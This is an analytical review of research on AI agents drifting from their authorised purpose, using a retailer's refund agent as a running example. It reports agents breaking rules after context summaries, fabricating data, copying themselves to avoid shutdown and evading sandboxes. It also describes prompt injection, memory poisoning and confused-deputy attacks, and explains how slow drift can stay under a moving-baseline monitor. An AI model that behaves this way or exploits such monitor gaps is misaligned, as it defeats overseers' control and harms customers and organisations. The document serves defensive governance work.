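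In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) let models write the summaries. In one scenario, an assistant with a rule against emailing anyone outside the company refuses to send a contract to an outside lawyer. After its software summarises the conversation, it sends the contract when asked again. None of the seven models Chen tested broke any rules when the rules were in full view. After a summary, they broke them in 30% of cases, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. For 81 of the cases with a summary, Chen had other models judge whether the rule was still in it. Agents broke the rule in 40% of the cases where it was missing and in none where it remained.

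After a summary, violations rose most for rules specific to one organisation, such as a spending limit. They rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for general norms such as not disclosing someone's social security number, which models tend to respect without being told. The retailer's rule that refunds are only for damaged or missing goods is similarly vulnerable, because a model has no general reason to refuse a refund to an unhappy customer.

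The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the one that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of cases when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's, although each figure comes from only 15 cases. The retailer could therefore cause drift by changing the model that writes the summaries, which nobody thinks of as a safeguard. Chen deliberately kept his summaries short, and the violation rate fell to 7% with longer ones, so 30% is not an estimate for ordinary use. He also found no loss when the rule was in the system message, which holds standing instructions that such software normally leaves intact.

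### Drift among several agents

When agents work together, they can move away from a task without any one of them making an obvious mistake. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for Australia's industry department, calls this "shared-understanding drift". The agents adapt to one another's words, files and habits, and over time these stop matching the facts or what the person who set the task meant. Each agent reasons validly from the information it has, but nobody checks that information against the original task.

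Suppose the retailer has three agents. The support agent gives a credit to a customer whose parcel never arrived, and notes "customer upset, credit issued". A second agent, which turns past cases into guidance, reads hundreds of such notes and reports that upset customers usually receive credits. The third, which handles the online chat, follows this guidance and credits a customer who is upset about the colour of a lamp. The note was true and the guidance was a fair summary of the notes, but the note left out the reason for the credit, so the guidance did too.

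Reid and colleagues' own, messier example comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event there when OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and every agent that came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed. The agents searched for four days, even though humans repeatedly told them there was no list.

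This case shows how a shared file can lead other agents to treat one agent's error as fact. Using models from different companies did not prevent this. Because the case began with a fabrication, it doesn't show that agents can drift without an initial error.

In some failures of this kind, an investigator will find no decisive step, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. Reid and colleagues call this "diffuse causation", and suggest that organisations decide in advance which people are accountable for the system, instead of relying on finding a culprit later. But a false note that someone planted could spread through the same files, and the later steps would look just as reasonable.

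### People who cause drift deliberately

Malicious drift can start with an ordinary user. An employee with a valid login might use the refund agent to send credits to a friend. Checking who gave the instruction won't stop this, because the employee is allowed to instruct the agent. As Siu and colleagues explain, the overseer has to ask whether the employee had the authority to set that objective. Support workers who hand out credits to calm angry customers also repurpose the agent deliberately, but they aren't necessarily malicious, since they may sincerely think management would approve. The difference is in what the employees know and want, which the agent's log doesn't record.

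An outsider with no right to instruct the agent can plant instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a customer's attachment. The agent may then mistake text it was supposed to process for an order. Siu and colleagues describe this as a new form of the "confused deputy", a computer-security problem in which a program uses its own authority to carry out a request from someone who lacks that authority. Filters that look for suspicious wording have limited value, because the same words would be legitimate if they came from someone entitled to instruct the agent.

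The confusion can also pass between agents. An agent without access to payments may ask one that has it to make a payment, and the request then seems to come from a trusted peer. Reid and colleagues warn that the receiving agent tends to assume the request has approval.

An insider with access to the agent's configuration can change what the agent is for. Saebo and colleagues point out that anyone able to edit the code an agent works on could override its instructions with invented security concerns, although they didn't test a real insider. Altering the instructions themselves would be harder to detect. If an employee quietly raises the retailer's credit limit, the recorded purpose is no longer authentic, which Copty and colleagues' definition requires it to be. A monitor that relies on that record will find nothing wrong. The best evidence may be the lack of an approval for the edit.

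Memory can separate the cause of drift from its effect by weeks. In an example from Siu and colleagues, a help-desk agent is investigating why a user, Bob, cannot log in. It reads a forged message saying that Bob is an administrator, gives him administrator access, and stores his administrator status as a fact. In a later session, it trusts Bob's requests because of its own note. Someone who reads only the later session will see the agent acting consistently with its records, and may blame the employee who was using it. Deleting the forged message would not help by then, because the agent relies on its note instead.

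### Can the agent itself be malicious?

Siu and colleagues use the term "agentic misalignment" for drift in which the agent itself generated the new objective. Their example is a coding agent that decides to copy itself to an outside server to avoid a shutdown. In their view, nobody could have authorised this, because no one in the system can give an agent the authority to set its own goals. They take the term from an Anthropic study by Lynch and colleagues, *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), whose subtitle describes language models as a potential "insider threat".

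Reid and colleagues are more cautious. They write about agents that plan, compete and even collude, but explain that these words describe patterns of behaviour and do not imply human-like intent or moral agency. Similarly, Arike and colleagues use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that treating a system as if it had goals can help predict its behaviour, and they make no claims about what happens inside it. But they leave open the possibility that advanced models have goals of their own, citing a 2024 experiment in which language models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values although no prompt had told them to.

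Saebo and colleagues' transcripts give some support to the view that agents can knowingly break rules, at least in the sense that they announce the violation. By the ninth request of the efficiency experiment, GPT-5 mini was explicitly planning to break its rule in every run. Grok Code Fast 1 told the user that it was exporting records without anonymising them. But neither case looks much like malice, because GPT-5 mini was adding a security check and Grok was open about what it did. If deliberately seeking a forbidden result were enough to make an agent malicious, an agent that anonymised customers' data against instructions would be malicious, which seems wrong. "Malicious" normally implies a wish to harm or cheat someone, and a plan to break a rule doesn't establish that.

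For overseers, it probably matters more whether the agent behaves differently when watched. An agent that copies its own history or has lost a rule should drift about as often in a test as in real use, so tests and spot checks will reveal the problem. If an agent drifts less when it detects a test, both methods will give false reassurance, and overseers will need the precautions they would take against a dishonest employee. They can take these precautions without deciding whether the agent has intentions in the human sense.

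There is little evidence on whether drift is malicious. Menon and colleagues saw signs in a few transcripts that models recognised they were being tested, but suggested that this may have led them to demonstrate flexibility by following the latest instruction, rather than to hide anything. An agent's own account is only partly helpful. In Arike and colleagues' experiment, the goals that models stated at the end agreed well with how much they had drifted, but Reid and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning may not match the strategy it follows. Ying and colleagues note that agents have already got around controls meant to isolate them, both in laboratory evaluations and in real use, but this doesn't show why they did it.

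### Acting before the motive is known

Suppose the retailer finds that its agent has issued 200 goodwill credits since lunch, all to new accounts. A summary may have left out one of the agent's rules, the agent may have copied an earlier run of credits, or an outsider or a dishonest employee may be behind it. Finding the cause could take days, and the agent will keep issuing credits until it is stopped. But the retailer can immediately ask the head of customer service whether she approved credits for new accounts. If she didn't, the retailer has enough reason to stop the credits before it knows the cause.

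This is a good argument for judging an agent's actions by authorisation first and motive later. Ying and colleagues take this approach. Under their definition, loss of control occurs when an agent takes an unauthorised action that changes something outside itself and nothing prevents the change. Because the definition doesn't mention intent, a computer can apply it without interpreting what the agent was thinking.

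This definition suits an experiment better than a shop because it counts a failure only once the damage has happened. Overseers want to step in earlier, which is difficult because goal drift, as *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes, emerges gradually from actions that each look plausible. The definition also leaves out attempts that a safeguard blocked, which can be useful evidence of motive. Twenty blocked credits, each with a slightly different excuse, suggest that someone is looking for a way around the safeguard, though a single one may be a mistake.

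Because the retailer doesn't yet know the cause, its first response should be easy to reverse. It can hold new credits until Monday and save the agent's conversation, memory and configuration before anyone alters them. Both steps make sense whatever the cause, and the hold delays honest customers' credits only briefly.

The lasting remedy depends on the cause. Restoring the missing limits stopped every violation in Ying and colleagues' simulations, but it would do little to stop an employee who can delete them again. Mistaking a software fault for malice also does harm. If the retailer suspends a support worker and later discovers that a summary had left out the rule, it will have punished her for the software's error, and her colleagues may hesitate to report the next odd credit.

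## How can a purpose be written so that behaviour can be checked against it?

To judge whether an agent has left its purpose, an overseer needs that purpose written down in enough detail to compare with what the agent did. Organisations usually have much of the material already in policies, job descriptions and configuration files, but some of it may be known only to a manager. Researchers have mainly tried bringing it together in either a standing record that covers all of a particular agent's work or a new policy for each task.

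### The intent profile

Copty and colleagues propose a standing record called an intent profile, which sets out an agent's purpose, functions, tools, data and prohibitions. They draw it from three sources, in descending order of authority. Organisational intent covers the company's policies, legal duties and security rules. Role intent covers the responsibilities of the agent's job, including when it must pass a case to someone else. Developer intent covers what the developer built into the agent, such as its instructions, tools and expected workflows. The profile has no authority of its own, so every entry should come from one of these sources.

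A language model reads the sources and sorts their contents into five parts. A short profile for the retailer's refund agent might look like this:

| Part | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Answer customers' questions about their orders, and refund them for goods that arrive damaged or not at all |
| Functions | Look up an order, check the courier's tracking page, ask for a photograph, issue a refund, pass a case to the support team |
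| Tools | Order database: read only. Payment system: refunds to the original card, no more than £50 in total per order, and only after the agent has recorded the damage or loss |
| Data | The orders and messages of the customer in the conversation, used only for that customer's question or claim |
| Boundaries | No refunds for a change of mind, no goodwill credits, no promises of discounts. Pass claims above £50 to the support team |

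This profile rules out some actions that the payment system would allow. Two £45 refunds for one £90 lamp break the limit because the limit applies to the whole order. A discount promised in the chat window crosses a boundary even though the agent has used no tool.

Software can check some entries far more easily than others. A few lines of code can add up the refunds on an order, but deciding whether a photograph shows damage takes judgement. Mondl, Maisel and colleagues (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, use a language model to translate agents' instructions and written policies into Cedar, a language for rules that software can enforce. On a medical benchmark, their rules covered substantially more of the written policy than earlier hand-coded rules. However, *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a system for checking agents' use of tools, warns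 that executable rules specify a policy but don't prove that it is complete. The profile above, for example, doesn't specify whether a parcel that the courier left with a neighbour counts as missing.

### Why one step is enough

Copty and colleagues express the comparison as a function, C(aₜ, hₜ, P). It equals 1 if the agent's behaviour at step t (aₜ) fits the profile (P), given the run so far (hₜ), and 0 otherwise. A run preserves the agent's intent only if C = 1 at every step, so one inconsistent step makes the whole run count as drift. Behaviour here includes answers, plans, searches and changes to memory, as well as actions such as payments. If the refund agent looks up a stranger's orders, it has drifted at that step, even if it never uses the information.

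This strictness makes sense as a definition because one wrong deletion can do all the harm. But nobody can compute C perfectly in practice, and under this rule a checker's mistakes accumulate over a run. If a checker wrongly flags 1% of legitimate steps, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about 39% of faultless 50-step runs (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *AgentPolicyForge*. They trained a model to check agents' tool calls against written policies, then tried it on another research group's recorded runs, which averaged about 15 calls. Only 18 runs were free of violations, and the checker blocked at least one call in 12 of those 18. If its mistakes were independent, a false-alarm rate of about 7% per call would produce that result. Organisations that adopt the one-step definition will probably want a separate rule for how to respond, because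 the definition treats a stray search and a fraudulent payment alike.

### Four classes of request

A profile can also help a monitor sort requests before the agent acts on them. Copty and colleagues use four classes:

- A **benign** request fits the profile, as when a customer asks for a refund on a smashed lamp.
- An **out-of-scope** request does not fit, but the person means no harm. A customer might ask the refund agent to recommend an electrician.
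- An **abusive** request deliberately puts the agent to another use without attacking it. A student might get the retailer's agent to write an essay because it is free.
- A **malicious** request has an explicit attack as its aim, such as making the agent ignore its rules and list other customers' addresses.

Any attack makes a request malicious, whatever else is true of it.

Whether a request is out of scope or abusive depends on what the person making it knows. If a support worker asks the agent for a goodwill credit that the policy doesn't allow, her request is out of scope if she thinks the policy allows it and abusive if she knows it doesn't. The credit is outside the profile either way, so the distinction matters mainly afterwards, when her manager decides whether to explain the policy or investigate her.

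### How well the profile worked

Copty and colleagues tested whether a profile helps a language model assign these classes, using 887 sample requests to 35 invented agents. They scored the results with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of requests placed in a class that belong there, and recall is the share of requests belonging to a class that the model places in it. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. For example, if 100 requests are out-of-scope and a model labels 50 requests as out-of-scope, 40 of them correctly, its precision is 80%, its recall is 40%, and its F1 is about 53%. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all the classes.

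When the model was given only the request and the surrounding conversation, its macro-F1 was 43%. Adding the company's policies and the agent's configuration in raw form raised this to 45%. Replacing those documents with the profile raised it to 79%. The largest gain was on out-of-scope requests, where F1 rose from 8% with the raw documents to 76% with the profile. Without the profile, the model misclassified most out-of-scope requests as benign.

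The profile came from the same documents the model had already seen in raw form, so it contained no new facts about the agent. The gain seems to come from having another model work out beforehand what the documents allow and forbid. Still, 8% is surprisingly poor for a capable model that was given the policies, and better instructions might have narrowed the gap.

The test data was also synthetic. GPT-5.4 wrote the policies, configurations and requests to fit labels that the researchers had fixed in advance, and MAI-Thinking-1, a Microsoft model, rejected samples that did not seem to fit. MAI-Thinking-1 also wrote the profiles, so the remaining samples may be ones where its interpretation of a policy agrees with the label, which would favour the profile. A manual review found that 98 of 100 samples were correctly labelled. A bigger concern than wrong labels is that the policies were short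 summaries, while a real company's policies are longer and may contradict each other.

The profile had a cost for legitimate users too. The share of benign requests that the model called out-of-scope rose by about 8 percentage points, although it called far fewer of them abusive. In a further experiment, Copty and colleagues used the profile for "input alignment", in which a model rewrites or blocks a request before the agent receives it. Refusals of out-of-scope requests rose from 49% to 85%, but the success rate on benign requests fell from 97% to 91%. That is about 14 more failures among the 237 benign requests. Writing the profile into the agent's own instructions did less damage, with 94% success on benign requests and 77% refusal of out-of-scope ones. No tools ran in this experiment, because one model simulated the agent's responses and another judged them. (The researchers also used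 profiles to review finished runs, which is a matter for monitoring.)

### A purpose that nobody wrote down

Adding a purpose to an agent's instructions takes almost no effort, and *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) simulated what can happen when a small company leaves it out. The company was a fictional Hong Kong asset manager with 38 staff and a compliance consultant who came in two days a month. Its agent had to email quarterly performance updates. It could search 415 invented contacts, but in the main version of the data only 14 were eligible for the email. Recipients had to be current clients, count as professional investors, and have agreed to direct marketing.

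One version of the agent's instructions named the task and these three conditions in a single sentence. The vague version said only that the agent "helps the team with client communications and quarterly reporting". In the main experimental conditions, a simulated manager kept complaining that the agent had reached too few people. The manager never named an ineligible group or lifted any of the three conditions, but told the agent to use what was in the system and do what it could.

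When its purpose was specified, the agent emailed ineligible people in 2 of 15 runs if the manager sent three messages and in 4 of 15 if the manager sent six. The paper's abstract wrongly pairs the lower figure with six messages. Voroshilov tested the vague purpose only with six messages, and the agent emailed ineligible people in 13 of those 15 runs. The fair comparison is therefore 4 of 15 runs against 13 of 15, still a large difference and unlikely to be due to chance.

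The breaches were also larger when the purpose was vague. With a specified purpose, the agent emailed either 14 or 31 people in a run, but in the worst run with a vague purpose it emailed 220. According to the full results, 131 of those 220 people (about 60%) had no demonstrable marketing consent. The abstract puts this figure at 94%, but that is the share who were ineligible for any reason.

Even with a specified purpose, the agent widened its searches beyond the eligible group in all 15 runs at both levels of repeated pressure. Its searches returned up to 213 ineligible contacts, whom it usually did not email. Whether this was drift depends on how the company writes the purpose. Every one of these runs counts as drift if the profile limits which records the agent may look up, but most do not if it limits only whom the agent may email. One reason for the looser wording is that an agent may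 need to search more widely to explain to a manager why the number is so low. But personal data deserve some protection from unnecessary searches, and after a wide search the agent is one action away from a breach.

Voroshilov also varied the data to see which condition the agent would ignore. In the main version, ignoring investor status would have expanded the group from 14 to 94, and ignoring consent would have expanded it to 140. The agent ignored investor status. In another version, where ignoring investor status would have added only 11 people, it ignored consent in all 15 runs. Voroshilov concludes that the agent chooses which condition to ignore based only on the size of the gain, regardless of legal importance. But an agent that only maximised the size of the group would have ignored consent in both versions. The results fit equally well with an agent that ignores consent only when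 ignoring investor status would add very few people. They suggest that a company can't use another company's tests to predict which limit its own agent will break.

This is weak evidence about how often real agents misbehave. Voroshilov worked alone, scored the breaches without a second judge, and has a commercial interest in advising Hong Kong companies on AI governance. The firm, its records and the manager's messages were invented. The main runs used a single DeepSeek model, and the replication was only two runs with GPT-4o. Both hit a step limit, one after emailing 28 ineligible people. In the study's favour, Voroshilov published the code and logs, and disclosed faults in the simulation that forced him to discard 51 early runs.

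Shang and colleagues tested on a larger scale whether writing the rules down is enough. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 requests in 254 simulated settings, half of them designed to produce a violation. Without the policy in its instructions, the agent broke it in over 98% of the episodes designed to produce a violation. With the policy included, it still broke it in 13% to 15% of those episodes, and it refused about 9% of legitimate requests. These policies were synthetic too, but the pattern is similar to Voroshilov's. A written purpose prevents most violations, but enough remain that an organisation handling money or personal data will want a separate check.

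### Adding checks to the written purpose

Voroshilov tested four controls that a small company could run. A stated purpose is the authorised task, repeated to the agent at every turn. A restricted search tool blocks any search outside the eligible group. A log records what the agent was authorised to do and what it did, and a final check blocks emails to ineligible people. All the runs below used the vague instructions and six messages from the manager.

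| Controls in place | Runs with wider searches | Runs with emails to ineligible people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Log and final check | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Stated purpose, log and final check | 11 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| All four | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Voroshilov concludes that each control is sufficient on its own, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The log doesn't affect what the agent does, and no run used only the stated purpose or only the restricted search. When the stated purpose and the final check were both in place, the check never blocked anything, so the purpose seems to have been enough in those runs. Yet the agent with a specified purpose and no other control had breached its limits in 4 of 15 runs. Repeating the purpose at every turn may have helped, but with such small samples, the difference between 4 and 0 could also be chance.

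The experiment counts emails to ineligible people, and the final check blocks those emails, so a score of zero mainly confirms that the software worked. The side effects are more informative. With only the log and the final check, the agent tried to email ineligible people 2 to 12 times per run, and in two runs it emailed nobody. It needed 38 to 51 steps, compared with 19 to 25 when all four controls were in place. A check can stop an agent without helping it do its job, so the agent also needs a clear statement of what it should be doing.

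These controls worked so cleanly partly because three database fields determined who was eligible. The retailer could build an equally firm check for its £50 limit, but it would have to rely on a person or a fallible model to judge what counts as "damaged".

### A policy for each task

A standing profile suits an agent with one job. But a personal assistant may sort its user's photographs in the morning and pay her bills in the afternoon, and a profile that covers both jobs would let it make payments while sorting photographs. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) therefore proposes Conseca, a system that writes a new policy for each task.

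When the user makes a request, a language model reads it together with the documentation for the agent's tools and some "trusted context", which is information the developer considers safe from attackers, such as the user's address book and folder names. The model then writes a policy specifying, for each tool, whether the agent may use it, with what inputs, and why. Ordinary code checks every action against this policy. The model that writes the policy never reads incoming emails or web pages, so an attacker cannot change the policy by planting instructions there.

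In one example, a user, Alice, asks the agent to go through her unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. The policy lets the agent send emails from Alice to addresses at her workplace if the subject line contains the word "urgent", and forbids it to delete anything. The ban on deletion is sensible, but the subject-line rule would block a reply headed "Server down", so a precise rule can still fail to match what the user meant.

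Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 office tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model. The agent completed an average of 14 tasks with no policy and 12 with Conseca. It completed 12.2 under a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion, and none under one that forbade all changes, since every task required it to write something. They also planted an email asking for security messages to be forwarded to an employee. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had told the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The fixed policy that forbade only deletion did not prevent inappropriate forwarding. One planted email is a very small security test, but Google has since added the idea to Gemini CLI, its command-line coding agent, as a setting that is off by default.

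Conseca checks each action separately, so it cannot make one action depend on what the agent found earlier. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds this ability. Suppose a user asks her agent to refund the person who sent her money last week. The policy is written before anyone has looked up who that was. A simple list of permitted tools would have to allow payments of any amount to anyone. Sapien can require the agent to read the transactions first, and then pay only a sender and an amount that appear in them. The retailer could do the same in its standing profile by limiting each refund to the price shown in an order that the agent has looked up.

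Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien by assuming that an attacker already controlled the agent and checking whether the policy would permit any series of actions that achieved the attacker's goal. On a benchmark of short tasks, Sapien ruled out 93% to 95% of attacks, compared with 83% to 87% for a list of permitted tools. On longer tasks with Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sapien ruled out 65% and the list 32%. Sapien's predecessor, Conseca, also limits the inputs to each tool, so the comparison with a list exaggerates Sapien's advantage over Conseca. With Sapien, the agent completed between 1 and 5 fewer of the 97 short tasks. Some failures came from wrong guesses about data, as when a policy required "London Luxury Hotel" and the database contained "London Luxury".

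Policies of this kind need checking, like any text a model writes. *Environment Steering* (2026), which also used a model to write rules for each task, checked the rules by hand and warned that such rules may be too strict, too loose, irrelevant or missing.

For an organisation, the larger difficulty is deciding who has the authority to say what the agent should do. Conseca and Sapien both take this from the user's request. That suits a personal assistant but not the refund agent, because a customer who asked for £500 would receive a policy that allowed £500. A support worker who asked for a goodwill credit would also get a policy that permitted one, and the staff habit would look authorised in every log. Tsai and Bagdasarian expect developers to combine generated policies with expert-written ones. The retailer's standing profile could set the outer limits, and a policy for each conversation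 could narrow them, for example to the one order the customer is asking about.

### Can a written purpose stay accurate?

A critic might say that no written purpose can work for long, because a precise one goes out of date and a vague one permits almost anything. The objection to vague purposes is well supported. Voroshilov's vague instructions led to breaches in most runs, and Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that a vague request produces a wide policy that may permit harmful actions.

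Even a precise policy can make an agent almost useless if it fits the agent's work badly. *ActGov* (2026) tested policies that models had learned from example tasks. With nobody attacking it, an agent completed about 77% of the test tasks without a policy, 60% with a policy learned from similar tasks, and 10% with one learned from a different benchmark. The last result is an extreme case, because a company's work rarely changes that much at once.

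A purpose can be precise about limits and loose about methods, so the choice between precise and vague is less stark than the objection implies. Voroshilov's single sentence specified exactly who could receive the emails, but let the agent decide how to find them and much of what to write. Limits like these should go out of date more slowly than detailed instructions. The £50 limit would still work with a new courier or a redesigned order database, while a rule to check a particular tracking page would not. The profile can also include an instruction to ask a person about unforeseen cases, such as the parcel at the neighbour's house.

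Limits still change, and an outdated profile causes different problems depending on whether the change widens or narrows the agent's purpose. A newly approved use that is missing from the profile sets off false alarms, and annoyed staff will probably get the profile corrected. But if the head of customer service ends goodwill credits and nobody removes them from the profile, the agent can keep issuing them without setting off an alarm. An organisation should therefore take particular care to record decisions that narrow an agent's purpose, because these omissions are likely to go unnoticed.

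Copty and colleagues assume that the sources of a profile are authentic, but authentic sources may still be incomplete, inconsistent or old. They expect an organisation to extract a new profile only when the agent's configuration or the governing policies change, which they think will be infrequent. But a manager may approve a change in a meeting without altering any document, and then nothing prompts a new profile.

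Naming the decision behind each entry would help. The retailer's profile could list "goodwill credits up to £20" with a note that the head of customer service approved them on 4 May and will review them on 4 August. Someone could forge such an entry, and even a genuine one wouldn't prove that she was entitled to make the decision. But the entry would show whom to ask when the monitor flags a credit or an auditor questions why it didn't.

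## Can monitoring tell drift from legitimate change?

An intent profile lets software block a £60 refund, but it won't reveal a change spread over hundreds of individually permitted refunds. A monitor can detect such a change only by comparing the agent's recent behaviour with its earlier behaviour. The comparison can show how much the behaviour changed, but not whether anyone approved the change.

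### From a log to an alarm

First, someone decides what the monitor should record, usually which tools the agent calls, in what order, and with what inputs, such as the amount of each refund. The monitor then builds a baseline from records collected over a period when people believe the agent is working properly. After that, it regularly measures how far the latest stretch of work (the "window") is from the baseline and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold.

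For a single number, such as the average refund, the distance can be a percentage. For a mix of actions, a common measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of proportions. Suppose that in the baseline, 80% of the refund agent's tool calls looked up orders and 20% issued refunds, while last week the figures were 40% and 60%. The monitor first averages the two sets, which gives 60% and 40%. It then measures how far each set is from this average and takes the mean of the two results. If P is the baseline, Q is last week and M is the average, the formula is:

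JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where KL(P, M) is the sum of p × log₂(p ÷ m) over all actions.

For the baseline, 0.8 × log₂(0.8 ÷ 0.6) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2 ÷ 0.4) is about 0.132. For last week, 0.4 × log₂(0.4 ÷ 0.6) + 0.6 × log₂(0.6 ÷ 0.4) is about 0.117. The divergence is the average of the two, about 0.12, on a scale from 0 (identical proportions) to 1 (no actions in common). This score looks low even though the share of refunds tripled, so it is hard to choose a threshold by intuition.

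These proportions also don't reflect the sequence of actions. If an agent starts issuing the refund before it looks up the order, it still makes the same calls, so its score stays at 0. The monitor can detect this change only if it counts pairs or longer sequences of actions.

An unchanged agent will also score above 0, because no two weeks are alike. *AgentMark* (2026), a paper on hiding identifying marks in agents' behaviour, measured how much the same agents varied when they repeated the same tasks. The divergence was only 0.07 to 0.08 at the first step, but over whole runs it was 0.18 on a set of tool-use tasks and 0.46 in a simulated household, because small early differences led to different later steps. Pooling hundreds of runs should reduce this variation, but a monitor's threshold still has to be higher than the agent's ordinary variation.

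In *From Admission to Invariants*, Fernandez (2026) argues that rules about single actions can't replace such a comparison. An agent can leave its original pattern of work without taking any forbidden action. A system that records only "no violation" then has the same record as it would if the agent had kept to that pattern, so no analysis of the record can tell the two histories apart. The proof assumes that systems check each action without regard to earlier ones, which Fernandez believes is true of every practical system he knows. But a £50 limit on the total refunded per order already depends on earlier actions, and so would a weekly refund budget. His conclusion holds for simple permission checks, but it covers fewer systems than he suggests.

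### A separate baseline for each goal

A monitor that uses a single baseline can flag a change in the agent's workload as a change in its behaviour. During a courier strike, the refund agent handles more lost parcels and fewer routine questions, so its mix of actions shifts even if it treats each kind of case as before.

To tell drift from legitimate change, *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a design for supervising agents while they run, gives each of an agent's goals its own baseline. For each goal, the monitor records how often the agent uses each tool and in what sequences, and compares new behaviour with that record using Jensen-Shannon divergence. For quantities such as response time, it uses the Mann-Whitney U test, which checks whether recent values tend to be higher or lower than earlier ones. The thresholds for detecting drift depend on how much the agent's behaviour has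 varied in the past. The monitor gives a new goal the baseline of a similar one if there is one, and otherwise starts with cautious thresholds.

One example in MI9 is a compliance agent that sends fewer alerts although its goal is still "monitor trading thresholds". Because the goal hasn't changed, the monitor flags the agent for human review. An alarm in MI9 is a reason to look more closely and does not count as a violation.

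The design works only if the monitor can identify the goal the agent is pursuing. In MI9, the agent can declare a new goal, and the monitor adopts a new baseline if the agent's behaviour and "external context" fit the declaration. Wang, Singhal and colleagues also want the monitor to keep checking for manipulated goals. But a fraudster might persuade the refund agent that its goal is now to keep unhappy customers loyal, and the agent's behaviour would then fit that goal. The safeguard depends on what counts as external context, and the design does not require this to include approval from someone with the authority to give it.

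The evidence for MI9 is simulated. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 1,033 scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the supervision logs for them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the logs. The reported detection rate is 99.8%. The reported false positive rate, about 0.01%, is the number of false alarms divided by the number of detections, so it doesn't measure the share of legitimate behaviour that the monitor would flag. Most scenarios contain attacks, such as planted instructions or poisoned data, and the drift detector wasn't tested on its own. These results therefore don't show whether separate baselines help.

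### Many measures in one score

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, combines twelve measures of a group of agents into one score, the Agent Stability Index:

| Group of measures | Weight | What the three measures in the group cover |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of answers to equivalent questions, stability of the reasoning, match between confidence and accuracy |
| Tool use | 0.25 | Which tools the agents choose, in what order, and with what inputs |
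| Coordination | 0.25 | How often the agents agree, how many messages a handover takes, whether each agent keeps to its role |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Length of answers, new kinds of error, how often humans intervene |

Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable. The index averages the three measures in each group and then takes a weighted sum of those averages. An agent's first 20 interactions are the baseline, and the monitor recalculates the index over windows of 50 interactions. It reports drift when the index is below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

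A combined score can hide a serious change in one measure. Suppose the refund agent begins to issue very different amounts but otherwise works as before. Even if the measure for tool inputs fell from 1 to 0, the index would drop by only a third of 0.25, to about 0.92. If all three tool measures fell to 0, the index would be exactly 0.75, still not low enough for an alarm. The retailer could instead set an alarm on each measure, but false alarms would then be more frequent. If each of the twelve alarms wrongly goes off in 1% of windows, and they are independent, at least one will go off in about 11% of windows (1 − 0.99¹²).

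Rath's evidence is simulated too. According to his methods section, all 847 workflows were simulations with synthetic labels, although his limitations section refers to data from financial services and observation windows of up to 18 months, which could suggest that he followed real agents. In the simulation, drifting systems completed 51% of their tasks and stable ones completed 87%. These figures illustrate what his assumptions imply and don't estimate how much real agents drift.

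### Moving and fixed baselines

Work changes, so many monitors use a moving baseline, comparing each week with the weeks just before it. This risks absorbing slow drift into the baseline. Suppose the retailer's average refund starts at £10 and rises by 3% a week, and the monitor raises an alarm when the average is more than 15% above its baseline.

| Week | Average refund | Above the mean of the previous four weeks | Above the starting level |
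|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | £11.26 | 7.6% | 12.6% |
| 5 | £11.59 | 7.6% | 15.9% |
| 26 | £21.57 | 7.6% | 116% |
| 52 | £46.51 | 7.6% | 365% |

The third column never changes because the baseline rises as fast as the refunds. The mean of the previous four weeks is always about 92.9% of the current week's figure, so the current figure is always about 1.076 times the baseline. The alarm never goes off, although refunds reach about 4.7 times their starting level in a year. The average refund is still below the £50 limit, so a check on single refunds may not find anything wrong either.

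A longer window would help somewhat. Against the mean of the previous nine weeks, the excess would settle at about 15.6%, which would set off the alarm. But a rise of 2% a week would still go undetected, and refunds would be 2.8 times as high after a year. Someone who knew the four-week rule and could influence the refunds could raise them by about 5.8% a week without setting off the alarm. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) found that attackers can gradually shift what a detector treats as normal if it relearns from unverified data, and that outside constraints can limit this.

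Fernandez simulated the same effect with an agent that slowly moved from tools for reading data to tools for writing and sending it. With a moving baseline, the monitor's score rose to 0.388, then fell to 0.270 by the end of the run. The agent was still drifting, but the score fell because the new behaviour had become part of the baseline. A monitor with a baseline frozen at the start did not lose its signal this way.

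Fernandez's experiment doesn't show that the frozen monitor was better overall. In two of the three scenarios it finished with a lower score than the moving one, and the two scores are not on the same scale, because the frozen monitor's score also includes the riskiness of the tools and how far the agent delegates its work. In the third scenario, where the agent delegated through increasingly long chains, the frozen monitor scored nearly twice as high. But the moving monitor did not measure delegation, so this result shows the value of measuring delegation rather than of freezing the baseline. Fernandez worked alone and used simulated or scripted agents.

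### Resetting the baseline only after approval

In the retailer's example, monitoring against a fixed baseline raises an alarm in week 5. If the rise was drift, the retailer wants that alarm. But if the head of customer service approved the rise, the alarm is false and will repeat every week until someone changes the baseline or stops checking the alarms.

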